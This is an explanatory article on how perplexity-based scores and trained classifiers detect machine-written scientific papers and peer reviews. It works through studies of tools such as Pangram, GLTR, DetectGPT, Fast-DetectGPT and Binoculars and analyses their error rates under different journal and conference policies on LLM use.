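# Detecting machine-written scientific papers and peer reviews with perplexity scores and trained classifiers: methods and reliability

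## Why editors score the fluency of scientific text

Chatbots such as ChatGPT can now write both the manuscripts that researchers submit to scientific journals and conferences and the peer reviews in which other researchers judge them. Editors and conference organisers have responded by running manuscripts and reviews through AI-text detectors, which score how closely a text's wording resembles the output of a language model, the kind of software behind a chatbot. A high score can lead them to question the author, and sometimes to reject the paper before any reviewer has read it.

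Editors score the wording of papers and reviews partly because authors often don't disclose that they used AI. *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025) quotes a *Nature* report that fewer than 25% of authors in the American Association for Cancer Research's medical journals disclosed their use of AI, although the association required it. Reviewers' time is another concern. NeurIPS (2026), a large machine-learning conference, limited AI to copy-editing in its track for position papers, which argue for a view. Its organisers reasoned that generated prose can differ from what its authors meant, and that reviewers then have to spend time checking it. A detector needs only the text, so an editor can apply it to thousands of documents without anyone's cooperation.

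### How a text gets a score

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the text so far. After "the difference was statistically", a model will put most of its probability on "significant". To write, the model picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Likely tokens come up most often, so the resulting prose tends to be predictable to a language model.

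A fluency score measures how closely a text's wording resembles what a language model would produce. It has little to do with good English, and clumsy prose can score as machine-like. Detectors compute it in two ways. A zero-shot detector uses a language model's probabilities, without training on labelled examples. The simplest such score is perplexity, which is lower when the model assigns higher probabilities to the text's words. A trained classifier is trained on texts labelled human or machine and estimates which group a new text belongs to.

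Someone then has to choose a threshold, the score beyond which the software flags a text. NeurIPS, which rejected 178 position papers in 2026 largely on such scores, used version 3.3.2 of Pangram, a commercial trained classifier. By default, Pangram cuts a paper into windows of about 250 to 350 words and estimates the probability that each one contains AI-generated text. It flags a window when that probability exceeds 0.75. The paper's overall score is the percentage of its windows that were flagged. NeurIPS warns that a score of 100% doesn't mean AI wrote the whole paper, since a person may still have written many of the sentences in the flagged windows.

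### From nonsense generators to ChatGPT

Machine-written papers existed before chatbots. In 2005, graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote SCIgen, a program that produces fake computer-science papers with graphs and citations. According to the encyclopedia entry *SCIgen*, the program builds sentences at random from a context-free grammar, a set of rules for combining interchangeable parts. It contains no language model. The students wanted to expose conferences that barely read their submissions, and their stated aim was "to maximize amusement, rather than coherence".

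Other people used SCIgen to generate papers. The computer scientist Cyril Labbé catalogued computer-generated papers in more than 30 conference proceedings from 2008 to 2013. Scientific American reported that the publisher Springer had published 16 of them and the engineering society IEEE over 100, and that both began removing them. Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracting five papers because of clear evidence* (2021) describes another publisher still dealing with papers from SCIgen and Mathgen, a similar program for mathematics. But the problem was small, at an estimated 4.29 papers per million, and manageable, because anyone who read such a paper could see that it was nonsense.

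In *Tortured phrases*, Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov (2021) described papers that replaced standard technical terms with strange near-synonyms, such as "counterfeit consciousness" for "artificial intelligence" and "flag to clamor" for "signal to noise". They searched the literature for 30 of these phrases and found them most often in an Elsevier journal, *Microprocessors and Microsystems*. The journal's median time from submission to acceptance had also fallen, from 161 days for the volumes of 2018 to 2020 to 25 days for those of early 2021.

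They guessed that authors had misused language software to translate, rewrite or generate text. To test this, they used the GPT-2 output detector, a trained classifier that OpenAI had released alongside its language model GPT-2. It gives each text a score between 0 and 1. They ran it on the abstracts of 389 articles that the journal had accepted in under 30 days, and on five comparison sets.

| Abstracts screened | Number | Share scoring 0.9 or more |
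|---|---|---|
| *Microprocessors and Microsystems*, accepted in under 30 days | 389 | 81% |
| Same journal, earlier volumes, 41 days or more | 50 | 16% |
| Journals of the Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics (SIAM) | 50 | 0% |
| The same SIAM abstracts, machine-translated into Chinese and back | 50 | 20% |
| Chinese-language journal, machine-translated into English | 50 | 36% |
| Elsevier articles of 2021, all fields | 139,236 | 3% |

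The gap between 81% and 3% is far too large for chance, and it held at every threshold from 0.3 to 0.9. It is harder to tell from the table what caused the gap at this journal. The two SIAM rows contain the same 50 abstracts, but one set was translated into another language and back with Google Translate. This pushed ten of the 50 past 0.9, so a high score from this detector could mean translation just as well as generation. Cabanac and colleagues also reproduced many of the tortured phrases with Spinbot, a free website that swaps words for synonyms.

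The 3% figure is a flag rate, which is the share of texts that a detector flags when the truth about them is unknown. Nobody had established how authors wrote those 139,236 abstracts, so the 3% includes correct flags and mistakes in unknown proportion. Cabanac and colleagues complained that OpenAI had reported about 95% accuracy for detecting GPT-2's output without separating false positives from false negatives.

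They sensibly used the detector to decide where to look, then read individual papers. They found the damning evidence by reading: images copied from elsewhere, references to literature that does not exist, and a mention of a theorem that the paper never states. They estimated that the journal had accepted around 500 questionable articles, and Elsevier issued expressions of concern about six special issues.

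After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, an author could get smooth, correct English on any subject within seconds, without the tortured phrases that might reveal its source. In *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, Evanko and Di Natale ran Pangram on 46,500 abstracts and 29,544 sets of reviewer comments that ten AACR journals received from 2021 to 2024. The software detected AI-generated text in 0.22% of abstracts from before ChatGPT (2021 to September 2022) and 23% of those from 2024. For reviewer comments, the share rose from 0.03% to 4.8%. These increases are hard to explain except by real use of language models. But the scores could not distinguish text that a model had written from text that it had translated or edited, and that difference can determine whether a submission or review broke a journal's rules.

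### The same flag under two rules

Scientific text can be unaided (written entirely by a person), AI-polished (drafted by a person, then edited for language by a model) or fully generated (written by a model from a prompt, with no human draft). A lot of real writing falls between these categories. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, simulated a reviewer who jots down key points and has a model expand them, which turned notes of 163 words into reviews of 679 words on average. Kumar, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *MixRevDetect*, studied reviews in which a person makes some of the points and a model supplies the rest.

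Publishers and conferences have set different limits on the use of large language models (LLMs). A no-LLM policy forbids any use of an LLM in writing the text. A polishing-only policy lets people use one to improve wording but not to supply content. The NeurIPS position-paper track applied a polishing-only policy to authors, and Elsevier applies a similar one to reviewers. Panda (2026) explains in *Using AI in peer review with confidence* that Elsevier's reviewers may use a private AI tool to improve the language and structure of a report they wrote themselves, provided that they disclose it and the assessment remains their own.

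In 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) had two policies on LLM use in reviewing, because some researchers see it as an opportunity and others as a grave danger (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025, *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*). Policy A banned LLMs, except for inadvertent use through tools such as spelling checkers. Policy B let reviewers use a model to polish their text and explain the paper, but not ask it about the paper's strengths and weaknesses. Authors could use a model to help write their papers, so a high score suggested misconduct in a review under Policy A but not in a paper. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (ICML, 2026) stresses that the reviewers ICML punished had explicitly agreed to the rules they broke.

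To see how this affects a detector's error rates, suppose a conference receives 100 reviews and applies the same score threshold to all of them.

| How the review came about | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 1 | 49 | 50 |
| AI-polished | 3 | 27 | 30 |
| Fully generated | 18 | 2 | 20 |

The true positive rate is the share of violations that a detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of permitted texts that it flags. Under a polishing-only policy, the 20 fully generated reviews are the only violations. The detector caught 18 of them, a true positive rate of 90%, and wrongly flagged 4 of the 80 permitted reviews, a false positive rate of 5%. Under a no-LLM policy, the 30 polished reviews are violations too. For the same detector and reviews, the true positive rate then drops to 21 out of 50, or 42%, and the false positive rate to 1 out of 50, or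 2%. A detector's accuracy figure therefore means little unless the reader knows which texts the evaluator counted as violations.

Real detectors behave much like this. Saha and colleagues took reviews from 2013 to 2017, before usable chatbots existed, and had five recent models polish them. They then ran the results through Pangram 3.0 and GPTZero, two commercial classifiers that label texts "AI", "Mixed" or "Human". Pangram labelled 3.1% of the polished reviews "AI", and GPTZero 3.4%. A conference that allowed LLMs only for polishing, and punished only the "AI" label, would falsely accuse the reviewers in those cases. A conference that banned LLMs would punish "Mixed" too, but would still miss the polished reviews labelled "Human", which made up 74.7% of the total with Pangram and 10.5% with GPTZero.

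Saha and colleagues point out that NeurIPS 2025 had over 75,000 reviews, so a 3% false positive rate could mean 2,250 wrongful accusations. That number is closer to an upper limit than a forecast, since the 3% applies to polished reviews and not every reviewer polishes, but even a tenth of it would be a lot of people to accuse wrongly. Confusing partly and fully AI-written reviews also affects public statistics. The company Pangram estimated that 21% of reviews for another conference, ICLR 2026, were fully AI-generated, but Saha and colleagues suspect that this figure includes many reviews that people partly wrote.

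### Ideas, correctness and wording

One review in that experiment shows the limits of fluency scores. The reviewer had written "The results is quite surprising, and analysis is quite thorough." After polishing, this became "The findings are quite surprising, and the analysis is comprehensive." Pangram classed the original review as human and the polished one as AI, although both expressed the reviewer's own opinion. Someone could equally ask a model for a paper's weaknesses and write them up in their own words, and the review would then present the model's judgement in human wording.

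A detector's score does not indicate whether the science is right, because the detector does not check proofs or rerun analyses. One of the *Microprocessors and Microsystems* papers contains a baffling passage about football-playing robots and "dark coherent regulators". The GPT-2 detector gave it a score of only 1.5%, well within the range of ordinary human prose.

The signatories of *Reviewer Commitment to Authorial Accountability* decline to review papers whose prose appears predominantly AI-generated, because they can no longer assume that the claims reflect the authors' own judgement. They concede that such prose is an imperfect signal of how involved the authors were. Finding out where the ideas came from requires evidence beyond the finished text. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* requires reviewers who use a model to submit their original, self-written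 assessment and their exchanges with the model. In its less clear-cut cases, NeurIPS asked authors for a version history that included a draft from before the AI edits.

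## Perplexity: how predictable a text is to a language model

To compute a text's perplexity, a detector passes the finished text through a language model. The model writes nothing, and only assigns a probability to each token already there. The calculation has four steps:

1. Split the text into tokens.
2. Read off the probability that the model assigned to each token, given the tokens before it.
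3. Take the logarithm of each probability, reverse its sign and average the results.
4. Raise e, the base of natural logarithms, to the power of that average.

Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models*, a documentation page for a popular software library, gives this as a formula. For a text with tokens x₁ to xₙ,

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) )

where p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) is the probability of the i-th token given the earlier ones, and Σ adds up the logarithms for all n tokens.

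Suppose a model assigns the five tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2, 1/8 and 1/2. Base-2 logarithms make the arithmetic easier and give the same perplexity as natural logarithms, as long as the average is then used as a power of 2 instead of e. The negative logarithms are 1, 2, 1, 3 and 1, which average 1.6, so the perplexity is 2 to the power of 1.6, or about 3.0. This means the model's predictions were, on average, about as uncertain as a choice among three equally likely tokens. A detector flags texts whose perplexity falls below its threshold.

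If the fourth token is replaced with a rare technical term with a probability of 1/1024, its negative logarithm is 10, the average rises to 3, and the perplexity rises to 8. In an abstract of 250 tokens, the same swap would raise the perplexity by only about 2%, and ten such swaps would raise it by about 21%. A short text can therefore cross a threshold because of one or two words. *On the Salience of Low-Probability Tokens for AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) defines low-probability tokens as those with the lowest probabilities in a given text, such as the bottom tenth.

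### Other scores from the same probabilities

In this literature, log-likelihood usually means the average log probability per token, and perplexity is the exponential of its negative. In the first example, the log-likelihood is −1.11 in natural logarithms. Log-likelihood ranks texts in the reverse order of perplexity, so the two are interchangeable as detectors. Flagging texts by their log-likelihood was the most common zero-shot method when *DetectGPT* (2023) appeared.

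Rank is a token's position in the model's list of candidates, ordered by probability. It adds information that probability alone doesn't give, because a token with a probability of only 5% can still be the top candidate if hundreds of continuations are plausible. Log-rank averages the logarithms of the ranks, so a move from 1st to 10th place counts as much as one from 100th to 1,000th. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the candidates at each point. It is low after "the difference was statistically", whatever word the author wrote next.

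*DetectLLM* (Su, Zhuo and colleagues, 2023) compared these scores on news articles, Wikipedia paragraphs and stories. Seven language models each continued human texts from their first 30 tokens, then scored both their own continuations and the human originals. The results below are averages over the seven models, given as AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a score ranks a random machine text as more machine-like than a random human one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

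| Score | News articles | Wikipedia paragraphs | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| Rank | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Log-rank | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Entropy | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.39 |

Log-rank did slightly better than log-likelihood on all three kinds of text, and the ratio of the two did better still (0.86, 0.89 and 0.96). Entropy was nearly useless. Su and colleagues took high entropy as a sign that a machine wrote the text, which was wrong more often than right on stories.

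GLTR, a tool from 2019, colours each word by its rank among a language model's predictions and leaves the judgement to a human reader. The colours are green for the top 10 candidates, yellow for the top 100, red for the top 1,000 and purple for anything lower. Generated text is mostly green and yellow, with less red and purple than human text. Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush (2019), in *GLTR*, tested the idea on 50 texts from each of six sources. The human sources included abstracts from *Nature* and *Science*, and the machine sources were two sets of GPT-2 output and an automated news-writing system. A simple classifier reached an AUC of 0.87 using the share of words in each colour, but only 0.71 using their average probability. The AUC for average probability also varied more with the sources used for testing (a spread of 0.25, against 0.07 for the colours).

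They also showed texts to 35 students, who correctly told real texts from generated ones 54% of the time without the colours and 72% with them. The students had a short tutorial in between, which may account for some of the improvement.

Burstiness is a looser term for variation between sentences, which GPTZero has used alongside perplexity. *Comparisons of Quality, Correctness, and Similarity Between ChatGPT-Generated and Human-Written Abstracts* (2023) explains that people mix long and short sentences, while AI sentences are more uniform. One can also measure variation in predictability by dividing the standard deviation of the sentences' perplexities by their mean. Sentences with perplexities of 18, 20 and 22 would score 0.08, while sentences with perplexities of 6, 20 and 34 would score 0.57, although both sets have a mean of 20. In *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026)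 gave a classifier more than 60 features of chatbot and human answers to questions. The ratio of standard deviation to mean perplexity was among the most informative features, along with the density of stock AI phrases.

### Why generated text tends to score low

A language model's output is predictable partly because of how the software picks each token. It could draw from all the candidates in proportion to their probabilities, but these include tens of thousands of unlikely tokens that together come up too often. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, found that text produced this way drifted into gibberish. In one passage about stranded whales, GPT-2 invented a creature called the "umidauda". Developers therefore usually restrict the choice to the more likely candidates. They can also lower the temperature, a setting that shifts probability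 towards the tokens that were already likely.

Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-2 Large write 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each method, then used the same model to compute their perplexity.

| How the next token was chosen | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Human text, for comparison | 12.4 |
| Search for the most probable continuation (beam search) | 1.5 |
| Draw from the 40 likeliest tokens, temperature 0.7 | 3.5 |
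| Draw from the 40 likeliest tokens | 6.9 |
| Draw from the smallest set holding 95% of the probability | 13.1 |
| Draw from all tokens | 22.7 |

So the same model can write text that is far more predictable than human prose, about as predictable, or much less predictable. Perplexity depends as much on the model's settings as on the model itself. Su and colleagues found that the settings also affect detection, with the average AUC of log-likelihood falling from 0.99 at a temperature of 0.5 to 0.81 at a temperature of 1.

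Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that human text is less predictable because people avoid stating the obvious. A writer who always chose the most likely next word would tell the reader very little.

Developers also train chatbots on human preferences, typically by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and the training makes the kind of answer they prefer more probable. This can narrow the model's wording in two ways. First, raters tend to favour text that was already more probable under the original model, even when both answers are equally correct, according to research summarised in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026). Second, *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) shows that when people disagree, RLHF vastly overrepresents the majority's choice. If 60% of raters preferred "crucial"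 to "important", the trained model might write "crucial" nearly every time.

Direct evidence on whether this makes text easier to detect is mixed. Xu and Zubiaga (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability*, compared Llama-7B, which had no preference training, with versions of it trained with RLHF. They used Fast-DetectGPT, a zero-shot detector more elaborate than plain perplexity, on 100 human and 100 machine texts per test. After RLHF, the detector's AUC rose from 0.68 to 0.91 for replies to general instructions but fell from 0.91 to 0.84 for answers to technical questions, many of them containing code.

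Xu and Zubiaga conclude that RLHF makes text easier to detect, but for this detector, only the first result supports that conclusion. In that result, the human texts were experts' answers to biomedical questions, while the model was replying to requests such as one to explain badminton, so the difference in subject may have helped the detector. Further training also doesn't always narrow a model's output. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* finds that some models' answers vary more than the human texts they should match.

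### The choice of scoring model

An editor who suspects that ChatGPT wrote a review generally can't look up the probabilities that ChatGPT assigned to the text. A detector has to use a different model, and the perplexity it calculates depends on which one. Even the way a model splits words into tokens affects the score, as Hugging Face points out, so a threshold chosen for one scoring model can't be relied on for another. *C-ReD* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese texts, uses the same scoring model, GPT-J-6B, for all but two of its zero-shot detectors to keep the comparison fair.

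Mireshghallah, Mattern and colleagues (2023) found in *Smaller Language Models are Better Black-box Machine-Generated Text Detectors* that small models make better stand-ins than large ones. They scored Wikipedia paragraphs, stories and continuations by 15 models, including ChatGPT. OPT-125M, a very small model, consistently gave generated text a higher log-likelihood than human text. OPT-6.7B, more than 50 times larger, predicted the human text better and in most cases gave the generated text a similar or lower score, which closed or reversed the gap that a perplexity detector relies on.

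Log-likelihood can fail to detect a model's text even when the same model does the scoring. In Su and colleagues' tests on Wikipedia paragraphs at a temperature of 1, it reached an AUC of 0.91 when GPT-2 XL scored its own output, but 0.43 when Llama-13B scored its own. Llama's continuations were, if anything, less predictable to Llama than the human paragraphs were. This may be because a better model, sampling from its full list of candidate tokens, comes close to the variety of human text.

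Text from finished chatbots seems to follow the usual pattern of having lower perplexity than human text. Baidya and colleagues scored answers by ChatGPT and Mistral-7B with small models from the GPT-2 and GPT-Neo families, after matching human and machine answers for length. The chatbots' answers had systematically lower perplexity, which separated them from the human answers with an AUC of about 0.91. They call this an "inversion" of what one would expect from modern models, but GLTR was already based on the assumption that machine text is more predictable in 2019. Their texts were answers to everyday and reference questions, not scientific papers, and both chatbots were old by 2026.

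Perplexity also depends on how much context the model has. GPT-2 Large can read at most 1,024 tokens at once, so longer texts must be processed in pieces. Hugging Face ran a collection of Wikipedia articles through the model in separate blocks of 1,024 tokens and got a perplexity of 19.44. With overlapping blocks, which gave almost every token at least 512 earlier tokens of context, the perplexity fell to 16.44. A paragraph that a detector scores alone can therefore look less predictable than it would inside the full paper. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood*, base a detector on this dependence by measuring how much the earlier context helps the model predict each token.

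### A test on radiology abstracts

*Evaluating the Efficacy of Perplexity Scores in Distinguishing AI-Generated and Human-Written Abstracts* (Elek and colleagues, 2025), published in *Academic Radiology*, proposes using perplexity on medical manuscripts. Elek and colleagues searched PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, for "neuroimaging" and "angiography", and took the first 50 open-access articles that met their criteria, all in English and published before 2021. They gave each full text to a chatbot to produce a new abstract, and compared it with the original. The sample consisted of 15 research articles, 22 reviews, 12 case or technical reports and an editorial, although Health Imaging's *Perplexity scores improve identification of fraudulent AI writings* describes all 50 as research articles.

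| | Median perplexity | Middle half of the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written abstracts | 35.9 | 25.1 to 51.8 |
| Generated abstracts | 21.2 | 16.9 to 28.4 |

The AUC was 0.78, which is well above chance but weak evidence for an accusation. The table shows that an editor who flagged every abstract with a perplexity below 25.1 would wrongly flag a quarter of the human-written abstracts and catch between half and three quarters of the generated ones.

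The study also reports a p-value of 0.057 for the difference, just above the conventional cutoff of 0.05. This seems inconsistent with the AUC, since a standard rank test on 50 abstracts of each kind would give a p-value far below 0.001. The reported value may come from a comparison of means, which a few extreme scores can distort. I put more weight on the medians and the overlap than on the p-value.

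Elek and colleagues also tested three existing AI-detection tools on the abstracts. One was right only 36% of the time, which is worse than chance, while another reached 95% accuracy and an AUC of 0.87. Perplexity therefore performed better than one commercial-style tool and worse than another. Elek and colleagues present the score as a way to find "potentially fraudulent" abstracts, but the generated abstracts in this experiment summarised real articles, and a fraudulent abstract written by a person could score as high as any other human-written abstract.

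### Where perplexity misleads

Some human writing is predictable because it follows conventions. Methods sections reuse standard wording about consent, sample preparation and statistical tests, which a language model trained on thousands of papers can predict easily. Repetition within a text also makes it more predictable. Holtzman and colleagues found that GPT-2 assigned a phrase a higher probability each time it recurred, for the vast majority of phrases they tried. A section that describes six assays in the same sentence pattern should therefore become more predictable as it goes on, even if a person wrote every word.

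Detectors can also mistake text from a model's training data for machine writing. Mireshghallah and colleagues note that detectors that compare a passage with slightly altered versions of it can confuse a model's training examples with its own output. A model also tends to assign high probabilities to text it has memorised, so a much-copied abstract can score as machine-written. This complicates testing, because researchers like to use old papers that predate chatbots, and those are also the most likely to be in the training data. Gehrmann and colleagues reduced the overlap by choosing human texts published close to GPT-2's release or later. Elek and colleagues used articles from before 2021. If their scoring model had trained on some of those articles, the human abstracts would have had lower perplexity than new ones would, and the true gap between human and machine text may be wider than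 they measured.

Specialist vocabulary, by contrast, raises perplexity. The names of genes, rare species and unusual compounds are improbable tokens, like the 1/1024 term in the earlier example, so a generated abstract full of them can pass as human writing. The effect is strongest at the first mention, since a term is easier to predict once it has appeared. Common vocabulary lowers perplexity, which is one reason to worry about false positives for non-native writers.

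The hardest problem to fix is that the detector doesn't have the prompt. If someone asks a chatbot for an abstract about a rare lichen, the lichen's name might be the 1/1024 token in the earlier example. Scored without the prompt, those five tokens have a perplexity of 8. Given the prompt, the name might have a probability of 1/2, which would lower the perplexity to 2.3. The text was highly predictable to the model that wrote it, but a detector that receives only the finished text can't measure that.

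Prompts for scientific text often contain a lot of such detail. Elek and colleagues supplied whole articles, and a reviewer may paste in notes for a model to expand, as in the simulation by Saha and colleagues. Gehrmann and colleagues raised the problem of hidden prompts in 2019 and found in preliminary checks that the hidden text's influence faded fairly quickly. But GPT-2 could process only 1,024 tokens, while a current chatbot can draw on an entire manuscript throughout its answer.

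## Scores that compare a text with what a model would have written

A text can have high perplexity because a person wrote it, or because a chatbot wrote it in response to an unusual prompt. Zero-shot detectors built since 2023 are designed to separate these two causes. They estimate how predictable a text with the same content should be, then measure whether the actual text is more predictable. The best known are DetectGPT, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars.

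### DetectGPT: altered copies of the text

DetectGPT gets its estimate from slightly altered copies. The software blanks out random pairs of neighbouring words until about 15% of the words are gone, and T5, a language model that fills gaps in sentences, writes something plausible in each gap. After making 100 copies this way, the detector has a scoring model compute the log probability of the original and of every copy. The score is

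score = (log p(x) − m) / s

where log p(x) is the log probability of the whole original text, m is the average log probability of the copies, and s is their standard deviation.

Suppose a text has a log probability of −300, and its altered copies average −320 with a standard deviation of 8. Its score is 20/8, or 2.5, and nearly every change made the text less probable. A second text has a log probability of −340, and its copies average −338 with the same standard deviation. It scores −0.25, and changes were about as likely to raise its probability as to lower it.

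A model tends to generate probable wording, so small changes to its text usually lower the log probability. People choose words for other reasons, and some small changes to their text will usually raise it. The log probability itself doesn't matter much, because the comparison is between a text and its altered copies. If a text is about a rare lichen, most of the copies mention the lichen too, and the improbable name lowers their log probabilities by about as much as it lowers the original's.

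This works only if the copies read naturally. Random words would make almost any text less probable, whoever wrote it, and *DetectGPT* reports that the method performed poorly when random tokens filled the gaps.

In the main tests, five models continued human texts from their first 30 tokens, and each model then scored its own output. DetectGPT reached an average AUC of 0.97 on news, 0.92 on Wikipedia paragraphs and 0.97 on stories. Log-rank, the best of the older scores, reached 0.87, 0.87 and 0.96. The paper highlights its result on fake news articles by GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion parameters, where DetectGPT reached an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.81 for the best older score. But *DetectGPT* also found that detection got worse when a different model scored the text, and an editor can rarely use the model that wrote it.

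### Fast-DetectGPT: alternatives for each token

DetectGPT is also slow. Changing one word changes the context for every later word, so the scoring model has to process each of the 100 copies from the beginning. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, got rid of the copies. Their detector leaves the text as it is and looks at which tokens a model might have put at each position, given the words that actually come before it. By default it draws 10,000 alternatives per position. No draw affects the next one, so the model needs to read the text only once. The formula has the same shape as before:

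score = (log p(x) − μ) / σ

Now μ is the expected log probability if a model had chosen every token, and σ is the standard deviation around that expectation. The detector can compute μ exactly, without random draws, because the model assigns a probability to every candidate token. It weights each candidate's log probability by that probability and adds up the results.

Two made-up word positions show how the correction works. At the first, the model gives "significant" a probability of 90% and "different" 10%, so the expected log probability is −0.33. The log probability of "significant" is −0.11, slightly above the expectation, and that of "different" is −2.30, far below it. At the second, the next word is a gene name, and the model gives 100 names equal probability. Each name has a log probability of −4.6, which is also the expectation, so this position contributes nothing to the difference.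 With plain perplexity, the gene name would count as strong evidence of a human author.

When one model both proposes and scores the tokens, μ is the entropy with its sign reversed. Entropy was nearly useless as a detector in the tests by Su and colleagues, but here it is used to adjust for how hard each position was to predict.

On news texts from five models, Fast-DetectGPT ran roughly 340 times faster than DetectGPT, taking 233 seconds (about 4 minutes) rather than 79,113 seconds (about 22 hours).

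Bao and colleagues also tested text from ChatGPT and GPT-4. They couldn't see these models' probabilities, so they used two small open models, GPT-J to propose alternatives and GPT-Neo-2.7B to score them. Each test had 150 machine texts and 150 human ones. They reported the results as AUCs.

| Text | Log-likelihood | DetectGPT | Fast-DetectGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, news | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
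| ChatGPT, stories | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| ChatGPT, biomedical answers | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4, news | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4, stories | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| GPT-4, biomedical answers | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.85 |

Fast-DetectGPT averaged 0.93 and DetectGPT 0.72. DetectGPT did worse than plain log-likelihood in every row, probably because a peak in ChatGPT's probabilities needn't be a peak in GPT-Neo's. Fast-DetectGPT did best in every row, though on ChatGPT's texts it beat log-likelihood by only 0.02 to 0.03. Its lowest score for each chatbot was on the biomedical answers, the texts closest to scientific writing.

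### Binoculars: actual surprise divided by expected surprise

Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, used two closely related models, Falcon-7B and Falcon-7B-Instruct, a version of the same model with further training to follow instructions. The method has three steps:

1. Falcon-7B-Instruct reads the text, and the software computes its log-perplexity, the average surprise per token.
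2. At each position, the software works out how surprised Falcon-7B-Instruct would be, on average, if Falcon-7B had chosen the token. The mean over all positions is the log cross-perplexity.
3. The software divides the first number by the second.

In symbols,

log cross-perplexity = −(1/n) × Σᵢ Σᵥ pᵢ(v) log qᵢ(v)

Binoculars score = log-perplexity / log cross-perplexity

where n is the number of tokens, pᵢ(v) is the probability that Falcon-7B gives candidate v at position i, and qᵢ(v) is the probability that Falcon-7B-Instruct gives it. The two models must split text into the same tokens, or the software couldn't match their candidates.

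A low score suggests that a machine wrote the text, because the text is less surprising than expected. The published threshold is 0.901. The numbers in this table are invented to show how the ratio behaves.

| Text | Log-perplexity | Log cross-perplexity | Score | Verdict at 0.901 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine, ordinary prompt | 2.0 | 2.4 | 0.83 | Machine |
| Human | 3.0 | 2.9 | 1.03 | Human |
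| Machine, odd prompt | 3.0 | 3.5 | 0.86 | Machine |

The last two texts have the same log-perplexity, so no perplexity threshold could separate them. The ratio separates them because an unusual subject makes both models' predictions less certain, which raises the expected surprise as well as the actual surprise.

Hans and colleagues call this the capybara problem, after a prompt that asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara astrophysicist. The answer had a log-perplexity of 2.20, well above the average for both the human and the machine texts in their data. Its Binoculars score was 0.73, clearly in the machine range, but DetectGPT classified it as human-written.

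The ratio is less reliable for text that the models have memorised. Bob Dylan's song "Blowin' in the Wind" has a very low log-perplexity of 1.12, but the expected value is also low, at 1.22, so its score of 0.92 just passes as human. The US Constitution scored 0.76, which was too low to pass. Binoculars flagged three of the 11 famous human texts it was tested on.

Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT are more similar than their descriptions suggest. If Fast-DetectGPT uses Falcon-7B to propose tokens and Falcon-7B-Instruct to score them, μ equals minus the log cross-perplexity times the number of tokens. Both detectors then compare the same two quantities, but Fast-DetectGPT subtracts them and Binoculars divides them. Tang and colleagues ran both detectors with these models in 2026, and their AUCs differed by less than 0.01 on each of three benchmarks.

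In tests on news articles, creative writing and student essays, Binoculars caught over 90% of ChatGPT's texts at a false positive rate of 0.01%, meaning that it wrongly flagged one in 10,000 human-written texts. At that rate, it caught 95% of the machine-written news and 98% of the machine-written essays, while Falcon's perplexity alone, without the correction, caught 65% and 78%.

The 0.01% is harder to trust. The news set had 2,500 human articles, and 0.01% of that is a quarter of an article, so the figure means that no human article was flagged as machine-written. A detector with a true rate five times higher would still flag none almost 30% of the time. The figure also doesn't apply to the published threshold of 0.901, which Hans and colleagues chose to maximise accuracy on reference texts. The 0.01% result uses whatever cut-off gives that rate on the test texts. *Gen-Review* (Demetrio,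 Apruzzese and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter cut-off of about 0.85 on peer reviews. At that setting, the machine text from the odd prompt, which scored 0.86, would pass as human.

### Results on newer models

These results come from 2023 and early 2024, and performance has since fallen on text from newer models. The Binoculars paper contained early signs of this. Its main text reports that the detector caught about 90% of GPT-4 samples from a large public collection. But when Hans and colleagues had GPT-4 answer prompts from the same collection in March 2024, the detector missed 75 of 129 answers, or 58%. It missed only 4 of 129 from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro.

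*On the Generalizability of AI-Generated Text Detection* (David, 2026) tested Binoculars on academic text that newer models wrote from the titles of papers on the preprint server arXiv. It used a threshold that flagged 1% of the human texts.

| Writer model | Share caught | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 62% | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0.93 |
| o4-mini | 0% | 0.80 |

For Anthropic's models, the share caught fell from 49% with Claude 3 Opus to 6% with Claude 4 Sonnet. An AUC of 0.93 is compatible with a detection rate of 0% because most GPT-4.1 texts scored as more machine-like than most human texts, but the most machine-like 1% of the human texts scored as even more machine-like. The GPT-4.1 and o4-mini sets had only 667 and 800 texts, half of them human, so three or four unusual human texts could have produced the 0% rates. The GPT-4o set had about 4,000 texts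 and gave the same result.

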